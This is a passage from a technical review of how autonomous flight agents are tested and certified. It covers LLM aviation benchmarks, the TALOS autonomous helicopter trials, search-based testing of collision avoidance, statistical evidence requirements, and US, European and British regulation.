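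The strongest claim of a match concerns flying skill. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that perform manoeuvres in a simulator for training jet pilots. The researchers used flight records from real pilots, had test pilots evaluate the agents, and concluded that the agents could match a professional pilot's quality. Their initial approach used one pilot's recorded states as the agent's targets. This can show that an agent follows a given path accurately, but it doesn't test the choice of manoeuvre, which the pilot had already made. The paper also describes the agents' manoeuvres as more precise than the pilots', which would be evidence for non-inferiority but against equivalence.

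Drone racing involves more decisions, because a pilot has to choose when to overtake and how much risk to take. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that human pilots change how much risk they accept as the race develops, while the learned agents fly more steadily and safely. The expert pilot Marvin Schaepper, who raced against the agents, said that people who fall behind early often take riskier paths to catch up, which makes crashes more likely. An agent that matched this behaviour would be more like a human pilot but less safe. Schaepper also found it hard to plan an overtaking move against several agents flying close together in formations that people would struggle to hold, so agents that fly better than people can still make racing harder for the people around them.

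*PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 708 segments of real flights in two types of light aircraft. Each model received recent positions and other readings and had to predict the next ones. The best language model in the main test had an average error of 9.54 on the benchmark's scale, while a conventional forecasting program achieved 7.01 in a separate comparison. The language models' errors were lowest in steady flight and rose sharply in climbs and approaches, when altitude, speed and the aircraft's configuration change together. However, accurate prediction of a flight path does not show that a program can decide where to go. A program could predict the next second of a turn very well by assuming that the turn will continue, without any information about why the pilot began it. Some of the flights were lessons with an instructor, so not all the recorded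 flying was by qualified pilots working alone.

*Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* (de Morais, Giollo et al., 2025) compared the choices of pilots, novices and a language model in six scenarios, which ranged from abstract gambles to emergencies in flight. The model showed human-like biases in the abstract problems but otherwise tended to take risks in pursuit of the best overall result. This comparison is fairer than most because everyone faced the same questions. However, the participants answered a questionnaire, and pilots may choose differently on paper than they would with an alarm sounding. Six scenarios are also too few to show whether a model generally decides like a pilot.

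*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) shows the risk of judging similarity by wording. It compared nine models' radio messages with a human controller's. On a scale of shared wording where 1 means identical, the best score was 0.31. Showing the models an example conversation made eight of the nine sound more like the controller, but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. The researchers concluded that models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions.

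Guendel and colleagues recommended, but did not run, another test of similarity, in which pilots would watch recorded encounters and try to tell the model's responses from a person's. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports a test of this kind outside aviation, using simulated tasks such as opening a door or handling a pen. Evaluators compared an agent's movements with a human demonstration and chose the more human-like one. The agents fooled them most often on the pen task, where the visible differences were subtle, while one agent almost never fooled them on the door task. The results therefore depend partly on how much an observer can see, as with TacAir-Soar's jerky corrections.

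*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test of emergency procedures, does not compare models with humans in its main results. It gave 12 language models 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, covering a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper. The models had to read instruments and set switches while an imaginary colleague flew the aircraft. To succeed, a model had to achieve every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking any of its safety restrictions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but in all three attempts at only 53.4% of the tasks.

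In about 31% of the model-task combinations across all 12 models, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Pilots vary too, but the handbook score doesn't measure whether they vary more or less than the models. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting an engine, but missed something else on the list. Pilots in a hurry might also skip some of those items, or they might almost never do so.

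The models also had to work without the written emergency procedure, which makes the test harder than handling an emergency with a checklist at hand. To compare the 72.6% with human performance, Yuan and colleagues could ask pilots qualified on each aircraft to do the same 73 tasks in the same simulated cockpit, with the same information and scoring. The best model would look competitive if the pilots scored 70%, but would be far from ready if they scored 98%.

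## What happens in situations the rules did not foresee?

The aircraft's handbook had a procedure for every emergency in Yuan and colleagues' test. But pilots also meet situations no handbook covers, and an agent's rules can refer only to things its programmers thought to include. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu examined what happened when an autonomous helicopter moved from prepared test sites to landing zones that Marines had chosen in the desert.

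The helicopter was a modified UH-1, a military type large enough to carry passengers. It flew for AACUS (autonomous aerial cargo/utility system), a US Navy research programme for resupplying Marines. Aurora Flight Sciences developed the helicopter's decision software, TALOS (tactical aerial logistics system). Jewell, one of the three researchers, was a test pilot at Aurora, the company whose product they were judging. This is less worrying because they judged the product unready.

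TALOS scanned the ground with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. From about 200 feet up, it looked for a spot within its limits and planned an approach and an escape route. It estimated the wind by comparing the control inputs with the helicopter's track. If something moved into the landing zone during the approach, TALOS had to break off and fly the escape route to a holding point. A qualified helicopter commander was on board as safety pilot for every flight, as the US aviation regulator required.

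### How TALOS differed from the landing protocol

Aurora built TALOS in 2017 under a separate contract and with different limits, not as an implementation of the protocol that Costello and Xu showed to naval officers. Costello and colleagues later used the Navy's SWEEP checklist to judge TALOS's landings.

| | TALOS | Costello and Xu's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A clear circle 10 metres in radius, and another 10 metres to the nearest obstacle | A circle 75 feet (23 metres) across |
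| Obstacles | Nothing 11 inches high or more | Nothing that would hinder a safe landing |
| Slope | Less than 3 degrees | 5 degrees front to back, 2 degrees side to side |
| Elevation | Not checked | Below 3,000 feet |
| Power | Not checked, but the test team kept a margin of 5% | A 10% margin until touchdown |

(One passage in the paper gives the 10 metres as a diameter, but the total of 20 metres to the nearest obstacle fits a radius.)

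TALOS's limits were cautious. It needed 20 clear metres around the landing point, although the helicopter's rotor reaches only about 7.4 metres from its hub. Its slope limit was half of what a UH-1 can handle.

The flight tests therefore cannot show how well the protocol would work. It would have accepted smaller landing zones, but it assumes the agent can tell which obstacles matter, and TALOS often could not.

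### Controlled landings in Virginia

Military testers use developmental tests to check whether a system meets its contract, and operational tests to check whether it can do its job in realistic conditions. Costello and colleagues sorted the AACUS flights into these two groups afterwards. They set the pass mark for the developmental test at 25 autonomous landings, with no approach aborted because TALOS had broken a requirement.

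The researchers classified six flights at Quantico, Virginia, between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018 as developmental. The test team placed equipment cases in the landing area and drove a golf cart into it during some approaches. TALOS made 33 landings, found spots that met its limits, and broke off its approach when the cart appeared, which met the researchers' standard for passing.

The results list no aborted landings, but the safety pilot took over several times for reasons that did not count as aborts. On the first flight, TALOS chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, though both met all its requirements. TALOS stopped searching at the first valid spot, so it could not choose a better one. On another flight, the pilot took over to land near senior officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. Designers could reasonably leave the officers'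 visit out of the rules, but not nearby roads or people on the ground.

The tests also exposed problems with the flying. On flight 59F097, the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the plan did not match the helicopter's ability to manoeuvre. In winds of 14 knots gusting to 19, it hovered and landed safely but less consistently. Costello and colleagues did not consider any of these problems serious enough to prevent an operational test.

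### Field landings in California

The 15 operational flights took place between 29 April and 23 May 2018 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the California desert. The first five prepared the system for the new surroundings, and the other ten supported a large training exercise. According to the paper's text, TALOS made 46 landings, but the figures for individual flights add up to 47. TALOS's decisions were now judged by whether the safety pilot agreed with them.

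| Flight | Situation | What TALOS did | The safety pilot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59F111 | Four possible landing zones among desert brush | Found a valid spot in only two | Thought the helicopter could land, with careful teamwork by a crew |
| 59F119 | Marines had marked the landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags | Treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot | Took over and landed at the marked spot to refuel |
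| 59F120 | The rotor blew up enough dust to hide the ground from the crew | Landed | Let TALOS finish the landing |
| 59F125 | Marines needed water in an area with a lot of foliage | Struggled to find a valid spot | Took over and landed |

(The researchers describe flight 59F125 but leave it out of their flight-by-flight results, so their count of 15 may be one short.)

The brush caused trouble because TALOS rejected any spot with an object 11 inches high. Many of these objects were small shrubs or tumbleweeds that a pilot would have ignored. The landing in dust succeeded, although the developers had feared that the lidar would register the dust as an obstacle and make TALOS abort unnecessarily.

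Costello and colleagues concluded that TALOS was unsuitable for the mission and that the Navy would not clear it to fly. The senior officers they consulted agreed unanimously that it could not yet make a qualified pilot's decisions. Yet the researchers state that none of its decisions would have led to an unsafe condition. Its main weakness in the desert was rejecting landing zones that a pilot could have used, which is a serious problem for Marines who are short of water but a different one from landing somewhere dangerous.

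The evidence on safety is also limited. Even if all 79 landings were safe and independent, the true rate of unsafe landings could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The same safety pilot flew every time, and Aurora had built TALOS as a demonstration, with deliberately large margins. A later version could accept more landing zones if its programmers relaxed the limits, but it might then accept some bad ones.

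### Why a finite set of rules runs out

The sandbags show what happens when an agent lacks a concept. TALOS classified objects by size and had no category for markers, so it represented the sandbags the same way whether they were a signal or just in the way. A model checker could search every state of such a program without finding this fault, because no state distinguishes a signal from an obstacle. A programmer could add a rule about sandbags, but it would not help if the next unit marked the spot with coloured panels.

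An agent can also apply a sound rule and still make a mistake because it holds a false belief. Suppose an agent may begin an approach only if it has a usable escape route. On flight 59F097, an agent with this rule would have believed it was following the rule when it started the approach, because its model of the helicopter wrongly implied that the helicopter could follow the planned route.

Rules that work well separately can conflict. One rule might require an agent to break off if anything enters the landing zone, and another might require it to land immediately if fuel is very low. If a dog runs into the zone when the helicopter has two minutes of fuel left, the agent needs another rule to decide which comes first. The answer might be different if the obstacle is a fuel truck or if there is a second clearing nearby.

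Combinations of faults make this much harder. If engineers write a correct response to each of 50 possible faults, there are still 1,225 pairs of faults and 19,600 combinations of three. Most need no special response (a broken landing light, for example, does not change how to handle a fuel leak), but someone has to find the ones that do. Costello and colleagues include compound malfunctions among the conditions that TALOS could not handle, but they do not describe any flight that had one, so that part of their conclusion is a reasonable prediction.

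### United 232 and "Never Give Up"

In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all its hydraulics, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilots steered with the engines instead. They turned the aircraft by giving one engine more thrust than the other, and raised or lowered the nose by changing the thrust of both. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing.

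To steer with the engines, the pilots had to understand that thrust affects an aircraft's direction as well as its speed. An agent whose rules connect the throttles only with speed would have no reason to try steering with them. If it also had a model of how every control affects the aircraft, it could search for one that still worked, as long as its designers allowed it to steer with the engines.

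Alves and colleagues use the flight to argue that highly autonomous aircraft need a "Never Give Up" capability. A conventional autopilot disconnects when the situation goes beyond what it is certified to handle, such as when too many sensors disagree. The safety analysis assumes that handing control back to the pilots is safe. But they were considering aircraft with one pilot instead of two, who might be busy fighting a cockpit fire. The argument is even stronger for an aircraft with nobody on board to take over.

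The software would therefore have to keep flying in conditions for which it had not been, and perhaps could not be, certified. For a flight like United 232, Alves and colleagues suggest an adaptive controller, which adjusts its commands as the aircraft's response changes. For one like Air France 447, which lost reliable airspeed readings, they suggest following the procedure for human pilots, which was to hold the nose angle and thrust constant.

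The United crew improvised when they had no usable flight controls, while the Air France pilot pulled the nose up even though a simple procedure was available. An agent that could only hold the nose angle and thrust constant might well have saved the Air France flight, but it would have been useless on United 232. One famous success also doesn't show how often pilots improvise well.

Alves and colleagues think regulators should relax the certification requirements for this emergency mode. In this mode, the agent would abandon its mission and try to land as soon as possible, and controllers would treat the flight as if a pilot had declared an emergency. The researchers see a risk that manufacturers might use the mode as an excuse not to certify difficult situations they could have foreseen, or that the software might enter it when nothing was wrong.

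To reduce the second risk, they propose a separate monitor with a simple model of safe flight. For example, the model might specify that the landing gear should be up when the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground, except in an emergency. The monitor can detect that a flight has become abnormal even if nobody foresaw the cause, but it does not determine what the agent should do next.

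### Do newer agents cope better?

Software that learns from large amounts of data might supply some of the missing concepts. A language model could connect sandbags on a dirt runway with a landing marker because it has processed text about military landing zones, even if no programmer wrote a rule about sandbags. This is plausible, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect.

The best language model in Yuan and colleagues' test handled many emergencies without the written procedure. However, its training text may have included similar procedures, so its successes do not show that it could work out a response to something new. The models that Wu and colleagues tested had trouble predicting even climbs and approaches, which are ordinary parts of a flight, so that result gives little reason to trust them in unusual situations.

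A more direct test would use situations invented after the model's training ended. For example, testers could make up a new way of marking a landing spot, explain it briefly by radio, and see whether the agent lands there. They should give pilots and a rule-based agent the same problem. Some markers should be misleading, since an agent that accepts every unfamiliar object as a signal would be worse than TALOS.

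### Searching for encounters that defeat the rules

Engineers can find some unforeseen situations before an agent flies. *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms with Agent-Based Simulation and Evolutionary Search* (Zou, 2016) uses a method based on natural selection to find encounters in which collision-avoidance software fails. Zou mainly tested the method on ACAS XU, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

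Zou described each encounter between two aircraft with nine numbers. They gave the speed and climb rate of the first aircraft, the time until the closest approach, the second aircraft's position at that point (three numbers), and its speed, direction and climb rate. The search then worked as follows:

1. Generate 100 random encounters.
2. Simulate each one 100 times with random disturbances, and score it by how close the aircraft came.
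3. Pick two encounters at random and keep the one with the higher score as a parent. Repeat this to choose the other parents.
4. Create new encounters by swapping some numbers between parents and slightly changing others.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new encounters, for 30 generations in total.

If *d* is the smallest gap between the aircraft in one simulation, the score for that simulation is:

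```
score = 1 ÷ (1 + d)
```

A collision counts as a gap of zero and scores 1. A gap of one unit scores 0.5, and a gap of nine units scores 0.1. The search can therefore improve on a near miss before it has found any collisions. Zou counted a collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. He averaged the score over the 100 simulations.

He compared this search with random testing and with DIRECT, a systematic method that keeps dividing the range of possible encounters into smaller regions. He ran each method five times, with about 3,000 encounters per run.

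| Method | Collision rate in the worst encounter each run found |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 83–88% |
| Evolutionary search | 92–97% |
| DIRECT | 95–98% |

The random and evolutionary searches found similar-looking worst cases, but the evolutionary search found many more of them. In one evolutionary run, 1,744 encounters led to a collision more than 80% of the time, compared with 2 out of 3,000 in one random run. With so many examples, an engineer can see what the failures have in common.

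In the worst encounters, one aircraft was slowly overtaking the other while one climbed and the other descended. Zou suggests that the software may have rated the risk as low because the aircraft were closing slowly. By the time a small disturbance brought them together, it was too late to act.

He then excluded this type of encounter and searched for others. With 60,000 encounters per run and larger generations of 1,000, the evolutionary search found collision rates of 97–99%, while DIRECT got stuck at 84–88%. However, the second search had partly found the same weakness again. He had excluded encounters where the aircraft's directions differed by less than 15 degrees, and the typical new encounter was very similar to these, with directions that differed by slightly more than 15 degrees.

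Zou also tested ORCA-3D, which keeps several drones apart. This time he scored encounters by how close the drones came and how few were involved, because simple encounters are more likely in real life. In 500,000 random encounters with up to 11 drones, no drones came within the 20-metre limits he had set. The evolutionary search found failures in three of its five runs of 100,000 encounters each. In the simplest failure, one drone descended to avoid two above it and came too close to a fourth climbing from below. Each avoidance action made sense separately, but together they left the drone with no safe path.

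These results do not show how often the software would fail in service, because the search is designed to find bad encounters. Zou also tested his own version of ACAS XU, which he wrote from published reports, so some of the failures may come from his code or his simulator. He points out that the method is good at finding faults but cannot provide evidence that none remain. The search can also vary only the numbers an engineer gives it, so a search over speeds and directions would never produce a sandbag. Engineers therefore still need field trials like those at Twentynine Palms.

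### When the fallback is unsafe

Some failures will go undetected in both searches and trials. To limit the harm from these failures, Costello and colleagues propose using the SWEEP limits as a clearance envelope, with a predetermined response when the aircraft reaches the boundary, such as flying the escape route. Officials could then approve the aircraft based on what it will not do, without predicting every decision.

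Falling back on a predetermined response works only if that response is safe. Suppose a helicopter is 60 feet above a clearing surrounded by tall trees. Its engine can produce 100 units of power when healthy. Landing takes 80 units, and climbing out over the trees takes 95. The envelope requires the clearing to be empty and at least 88 units of power to be available, 10% more than landing needs. If either check fails, the agent must climb away.

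| What happens at 60 feet | Power available | Within the envelope? | Can it climb away? | Can it land safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vehicle drives into the clearing | 100 | No | Yes | No |
| The engine weakens | 86 | No | No | Yes |
| The engine weakens and a vehicle drives in | 86 | No | No | No |

The fallback prevents an accident when only the vehicle appears, but causes one when only the engine weakens. In the second case, the agent has enough power to land, but 86 is below the limit of 88, so it tries to climb and hits the trees.

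A designer could add a rule to land whenever there is too little power to climb away. This handles a weak engine, but if a vehicle is also in the clearing, the helicopter lands on it. A pilot might aim for the edge of the clearing and accept some damage. The agent will do this only if someone has included it as an option, so the fallback starts to need its own rules, which can have the same kinds of gaps.

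The designer could instead make the agent check, before it descends below the treetops, that it could still climb away after losing some power. To allow for a drop to 86 units, it would have to reject any clearing where the climb needs more than that, including this one, even when the engine is working normally. That is safer, but an agent with many such margins will refuse landings that pilots make routinely, as TALOS did in the desert.

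Existing aircraft have fallbacks with similar weaknesses. If the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, loses contact with its operator, it flies to a preplanned point and lands without checking whether the spot is clear. This is reasonable if people on the ground keep it clear, but dangerous if someone has parked there since take-off. On flight 59F097, the escape route used as a fallback strayed from the planned path, and an obstacle just outside that path could have caused a collision.

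An envelope also depends on accurate measurements. In his thesis, Costello simulated 729 combinations of errors in a radar and an infrared sensor, and fitted equations to predict the error in the aircraft's combined estimate of another object's position. Designers could use this prediction as another limit, so that the agent stops making its own choices when its sensors become too unreliable, but it would still have to fly the fallback with the same sensors.

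## How much evidence is enough, and what do regulators accept?

The most direct evidence that an agent is safe is a long record of flying without an accident. Such a record does not depend on a simulator or a panel of pilots, and it can include situations that nobody thought to test. The problem is that it takes many flight hours to build.

### The rule of three

If accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

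```
e^(−λn) = 0.05
λn      = ln 20 ≈ 3
λ       ≈ 3 ÷ n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent, representative hours with no events, the 95% upper bound on the hourly event rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule gave the limit of about 4% for the 79 safe landings by TALOS, the helicopter software. Solving for *n* gives the number of event-free hours needed to support a claimed rate. The last column below assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year.

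| Upper bound to be shown | Event-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One event per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 years |
| One event per 10 million hours | 30 million | 300 years |
| One event per billion hours | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

The first row is close to the recent rate for general aviation in the United States, which the NTSB puts at roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. A fleet could therefore show in about three years that its fatal accident rate is probably no higher than the average light aircraft's. But this comparison favours uncrewed aircraft, because most people who die in general aviation accidents are on board. If one uncrewed crash in 20 killed somebody on the ground, an aircraft that crashed every 5,000 hours would match the general aviation rate.

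The last row is the limit for a catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane. If flights averaged two hours and departures continued at the 2007–2016 rate, the world's jets would take about 60 years to fly three billion hours.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a fatal accident, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A single accident raises the hours needed from 300,000 to about 474,000, but does not refute the claim.

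### Independent and representative hours

Whether the flight hours are independent and representative matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a vehicle blocks the runway once in every 10,000 hours of flying. In 300,000 hours, the agent encounters about 30 blocked runways. If it handles them all, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to one in ten, or one failure every 100,000 hours. That may be tolerable at quiet airfields. But if the operator moves to busier ones, where vehicles block the runway once in every 1,000 hours, the same record is compatible with a failure every 10,000 hours.

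Counting flight hours overstates the evidence from repeated flights on one route. An agent that flies the same track every morning in good weather is mostly repeating decisions it has already made correctly, so 1,000 such flights may reveal little more than 50 would.

Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours from the failure rates of independent parts, rather than trying to demonstrate it by flying. If two hydraulic pumps fail independently, each in one flight hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A faulty decision rule does not fail at random the way a pump does. Two computers running the same rule will make the same wrong decision at the same moment, so the second computer adds no protection against that error.

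Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), quote the limit of one in a billion and ask how anyone could prove that an autonomous system meets it when the number of situations it could face may be "close to infinite". They point out that certification usually relies on hazards being finite in number, identifiable by engineers beforehand and unchanging during the system's life. All three conditions may fail for an agent that makes a pilot's decisions.

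### Simulated hours

Simulated flying is cheap, and testers can skip the uneventful parts. Instead of simulating whole flights, they can start each run with a difficult situation, as Guendel and colleagues did with encounters between aircraft, and multiply:

```
Accidents per hour = difficult situations per hour
                     × chance of an accident in each
```

Suppose a conflict with another aircraft arises once in 1,000 flight hours. If the autonomous pilot completes 30,000 varied simulated conflicts without a collision, the upper bound on its collision rate is one per 10,000 conflicts, or one per 10 million flight hours. Showing the same bound in the air would take 30 million flight hours without a collision.

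The saving depends on both factors. The first has to come from real traffic, and the second is only as accurate as the simulator. The Liverpool model in which the aircraft turned instantly overestimated the closest approach by 309 feet, and running it a billion times would not have reduced that error.

Situations that the simulator leaves out are a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of real flying involves something the simulator cannot represent, such as ground markings that have a meaning, and the agent has an accident every 10,000 hours in those conditions. Its overall rate is then at least one accident per million hours, 1,000 times the limit of one per billion hours, even if it has flown three billion simulated hours without an accident.

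### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three depends only on hours, so for the same number of hours it gives the same result for a carefully designed agent and a carelessly designed one. Bayesian methods let an assessor start with an estimate based on other evidence, such as proofs and expert reviews, and update it as the hours accumulate. However, an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability distribution over all possible accident rates. Nobody has good grounds for specifying the whole distribution, and a small change in its shape can change the answer a great deal.

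Conservative Bayesian methods require less from the assessor, who might state only that he is 80% confident that the agent has no more than one accident per million hours. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement. It treats a good agent as only just meeting his claim and a bad one as only slightly worse than the target, because a small shortfall is the hardest to detect by testing.

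Let *θ* be his initial confidence, *ε* the rate he is confident about, and *p* the target. After *n* hours without an accident, his confidence that the agent meets the target is at least:

```
        θ × e^(−εn)
─────────────────────────────
θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pn)
```

For a target of one accident per 100,000 hours and a final confidence of 95%, the hours needed are:

| Initial confidence in one per million hours | Accident-free hours needed |
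|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | None |

At 50%, the prior evidence saves nothing by comparison with the rule of three. At 95%, the assessor needs no flying at all, since he was already sure enough. (The two methods also define their 95% differently. The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this agent, while the rule of three describes how often a test would mislead.)

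Much therefore depends on the first column, which is a judgement. An assessor who says 80% when the evidence justifies only 50% will report 95% confidence after 173,000 hours, when the figure should be about 83%. Checking such judgements would require knowing how often agents with similar proofs and reviews had turned out to be that safe, and too few have flown for anyone to know.

Even with this method, a failure rate of one per billion hours is impractical to demonstrate. An assessor who began 90% confident in a rate of one per 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million hours without a failure.

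### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the same version of the agent flew all the hours. Suppose TALOS had flown 250,000 hours without an accident and its engineers then let it land near objects up to 20 inches high instead of 11. The old version would have rejected a landing beside a 15-inch tree stump, so the record contains no such landings, and the count for landings near objects between 11 and 20 inches high starts at zero.

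The engineers may be able to keep part of the record. They can feed the recorded sensor data to the new version and find where it decides differently. If there are few such moments, new testing can concentrate on them. This works best when the change is small and the rules are explicit, because an engineer can trace which decisions a rule affects. But as in an accident replay, once the new version decides differently, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. A repair made after a crash is also a change, so the engineers cannot delete the crash from the record and still count the other hours in full.

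The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Fisher and colleagues (2018) propose that an autonomous system should check in service whether it is still within the bounds of its certification, which they call self-certification. The system would carry models of its own parts and its safety limits. In their example, a sensor should report 20 times a second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty and stop relying on it. They note that a sensor that reports on time with wrong data is often harder to catch.

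### Combining the evidence

Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) say in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* that safe flight hours alone might be enough evidence for small drones in separate airspace. For larger uncrewed aircraft flying among other traffic, they call for a balance of flight tests, formal assurance of design and development, and operating limits.

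Engineers can set out such a balance in an assurance case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and the assumptions for each. An assurance case for an agent that flies cargo between small airfields might include these:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the rules of the air | Model checking | The formulas capture the rules, and the agent's beliefs are true |
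| It copes with emergencies like those in past accidents | Replays of reports that the rule-writers did not use | The simulator predicts what follows a different choice |
| Its rules cover what a pilot would consider | Review by independent pilots, with planted faults | The reviewers can put what they know into words |
| It has unsafe outcomes no more often than pilots | A non-inferiority test | The test situations resemble real flying |
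| The aircraft behaves as the models predict | Flight test | The flights include difficult conditions |

A further claim would cover the clearance envelope and show that its predetermined response is safe wherever the agent might need it.

Combining methods helps because one method can test what another assumes. In the blocked-runway example, model checking shows that the agent always orders a go-around if it believes the runway is blocked, but the proof assumes that the camera has seen the vehicle blocking it. Engineers could test that assumption by parking vehicles on runways and flying 3,000 approaches in varied light and weather. If the camera never misses a vehicle, the rule of three limits its misses to about one in 1,000. If a vehicle blocks the runway on one flight in 2,000, the two results together imply that the agent will continue towards a blocked runway no more than about once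 in two million flights. Showing this by ordinary flying would take about six million flights.

That figure covers only one hazard. The replays and the comparison with pilots would have to show that the go-around itself is safe, for example when fuel is low. The expert panel should look for hazards that the argument does not yet cover, such as a runway that is clear but flooded.

### Assumptions that several methods share

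An assurance case can look stronger than it is because people tend to count the results that agree. Suppose proof, accident replay and pilot comparison each miss a certain kind of serious fault one time in ten. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only one time in 1,000.

They are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that all three use the same model of the camera, that this model is badly wrong in one project out of 20, and that when it is wrong none of the three can find the fault. The chance that all three miss it is then:

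```
0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%
```

This is about 50 times the chance that independence would give, although the engineers would see the same three passes in both cases.

The most important shared assumption is the sensor model. The main Liverpool proofs took the agent's beliefs as true, and replays and pilot comparisons usually give the agent simulated sensor readings. The simulated aircraft is another shared assumption, because an error in how it turns or glides will skew the replays and the pilot comparison in the same direction.

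Different kinds of evidence can also share assumptions because the same people produced them. If the pilots who supply the rules also choose the test scenarios and review the results, a single oversight, such as forgetting about flooded runways, can weaken all three kinds of evidence. Flight tests share fewer of these assumptions because they use real cameras on real runways, but the same team decides where and when to fly.

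Fisher and colleagues note that each method uses its own simplified model of the world, and they regard keeping these models consistent as an open question. A result from one model may not apply to another that differs from it, but agreement between the models adds little if they are all copies of one.

A reviewer can test an assurance case by asking which results would still hold if one assumption were false. If the camera model is wrong, the model-checking result holds only for the autonomous pilot's beliefs, and the replays and the pilot comparison are in doubt, but the results from approaches to real vehicles remain valid. Additional approaches to real vehicles would then be more useful than another million simulated flights.

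### American rules in late 2026

Regulators do not publish a number of hours after which an agent counts as safe. A certificate means that an independent body has found that the system complies with the regulations. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, certification is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, and most existing standards barely cover autonomy and uncertainty, if at all.

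In the United States, Part 107 governs drones under 55 pounds. Crassidis explains in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that it generally requires an operator to keep the drone in sight, and that commercial operators need a remote pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has sometimes granted waivers for longer flights. Because Part 107 requires a human pilot, it offers no standard for software to replace one.

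A new rule, Part 108, is meant to allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review. A presidential order of June 2025 had set an earlier deadline of 1 February 2026. The draft the FAA published for comment in August 2025 would have manufacturers declare that their aircraft meet accepted industry standards, and move much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the operating company.

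The final rule may not differ much. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, as saying that what was already public was "very much what's coming". He also said the department wanted to avoid tying itself to particular technologies, which gives it little reason to require software to imitate a pilot.

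Larger uncrewed aircraft need a type certificate, which approves a design. The requirements for small aeroplanes are in Part 23. Since 2017 it has set out safety outcomes and left the technical detail to industry standards. Manufacturers have to show that each system performs its intended function in all the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. But many of the requirements still mention a pilot.

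### European guidance on aviation AI

In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) described its levels of AI, which depend on how much a human remains involved. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. A surrogate pilot would be at Level 2 if somebody supervised each flight and at Level 3 if nobody did.

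Until recently, EASA's detailed guidance covered only the first two levels. In June 2026, it published a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), that extends the guidance to Level 3 and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. The draft may cover agents like those in Soar or Gwendolen. EASA distinguishes between a system that draws its own inferences from stored knowledge and a conventional program in which engineers wrote every rule by hand. A Soar agent that proposes several actions and works out which to prefer looks more like the first, while a fixed table of landing limits looks more like the second. A developer would be wise to ask EASA early whether the guidance covers their system.

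EASA suggests that regulators ask an applicant what task the system performs, what the limits of its use are, and what it should not be used for. It also suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the operator will notice if performance worsens in service, and who is responsible for decisions in advanced automation. None of these questions is about whether a person would have made the same decision. EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

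None of this was binding by the autumn of 2026. In November 2025, EASA had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet responded to them, and a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

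### Law reform in Britain

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published *Aviation Autonomy*, its final report on uncrewed aircraft, on 20 May 2026. The report's summary gives the aim as "equivalent levels of safety to crewed flight". This aim specifies an outcome, as does the safety requirement in the CAA's older criteria, and leaves open how the software should make decisions.

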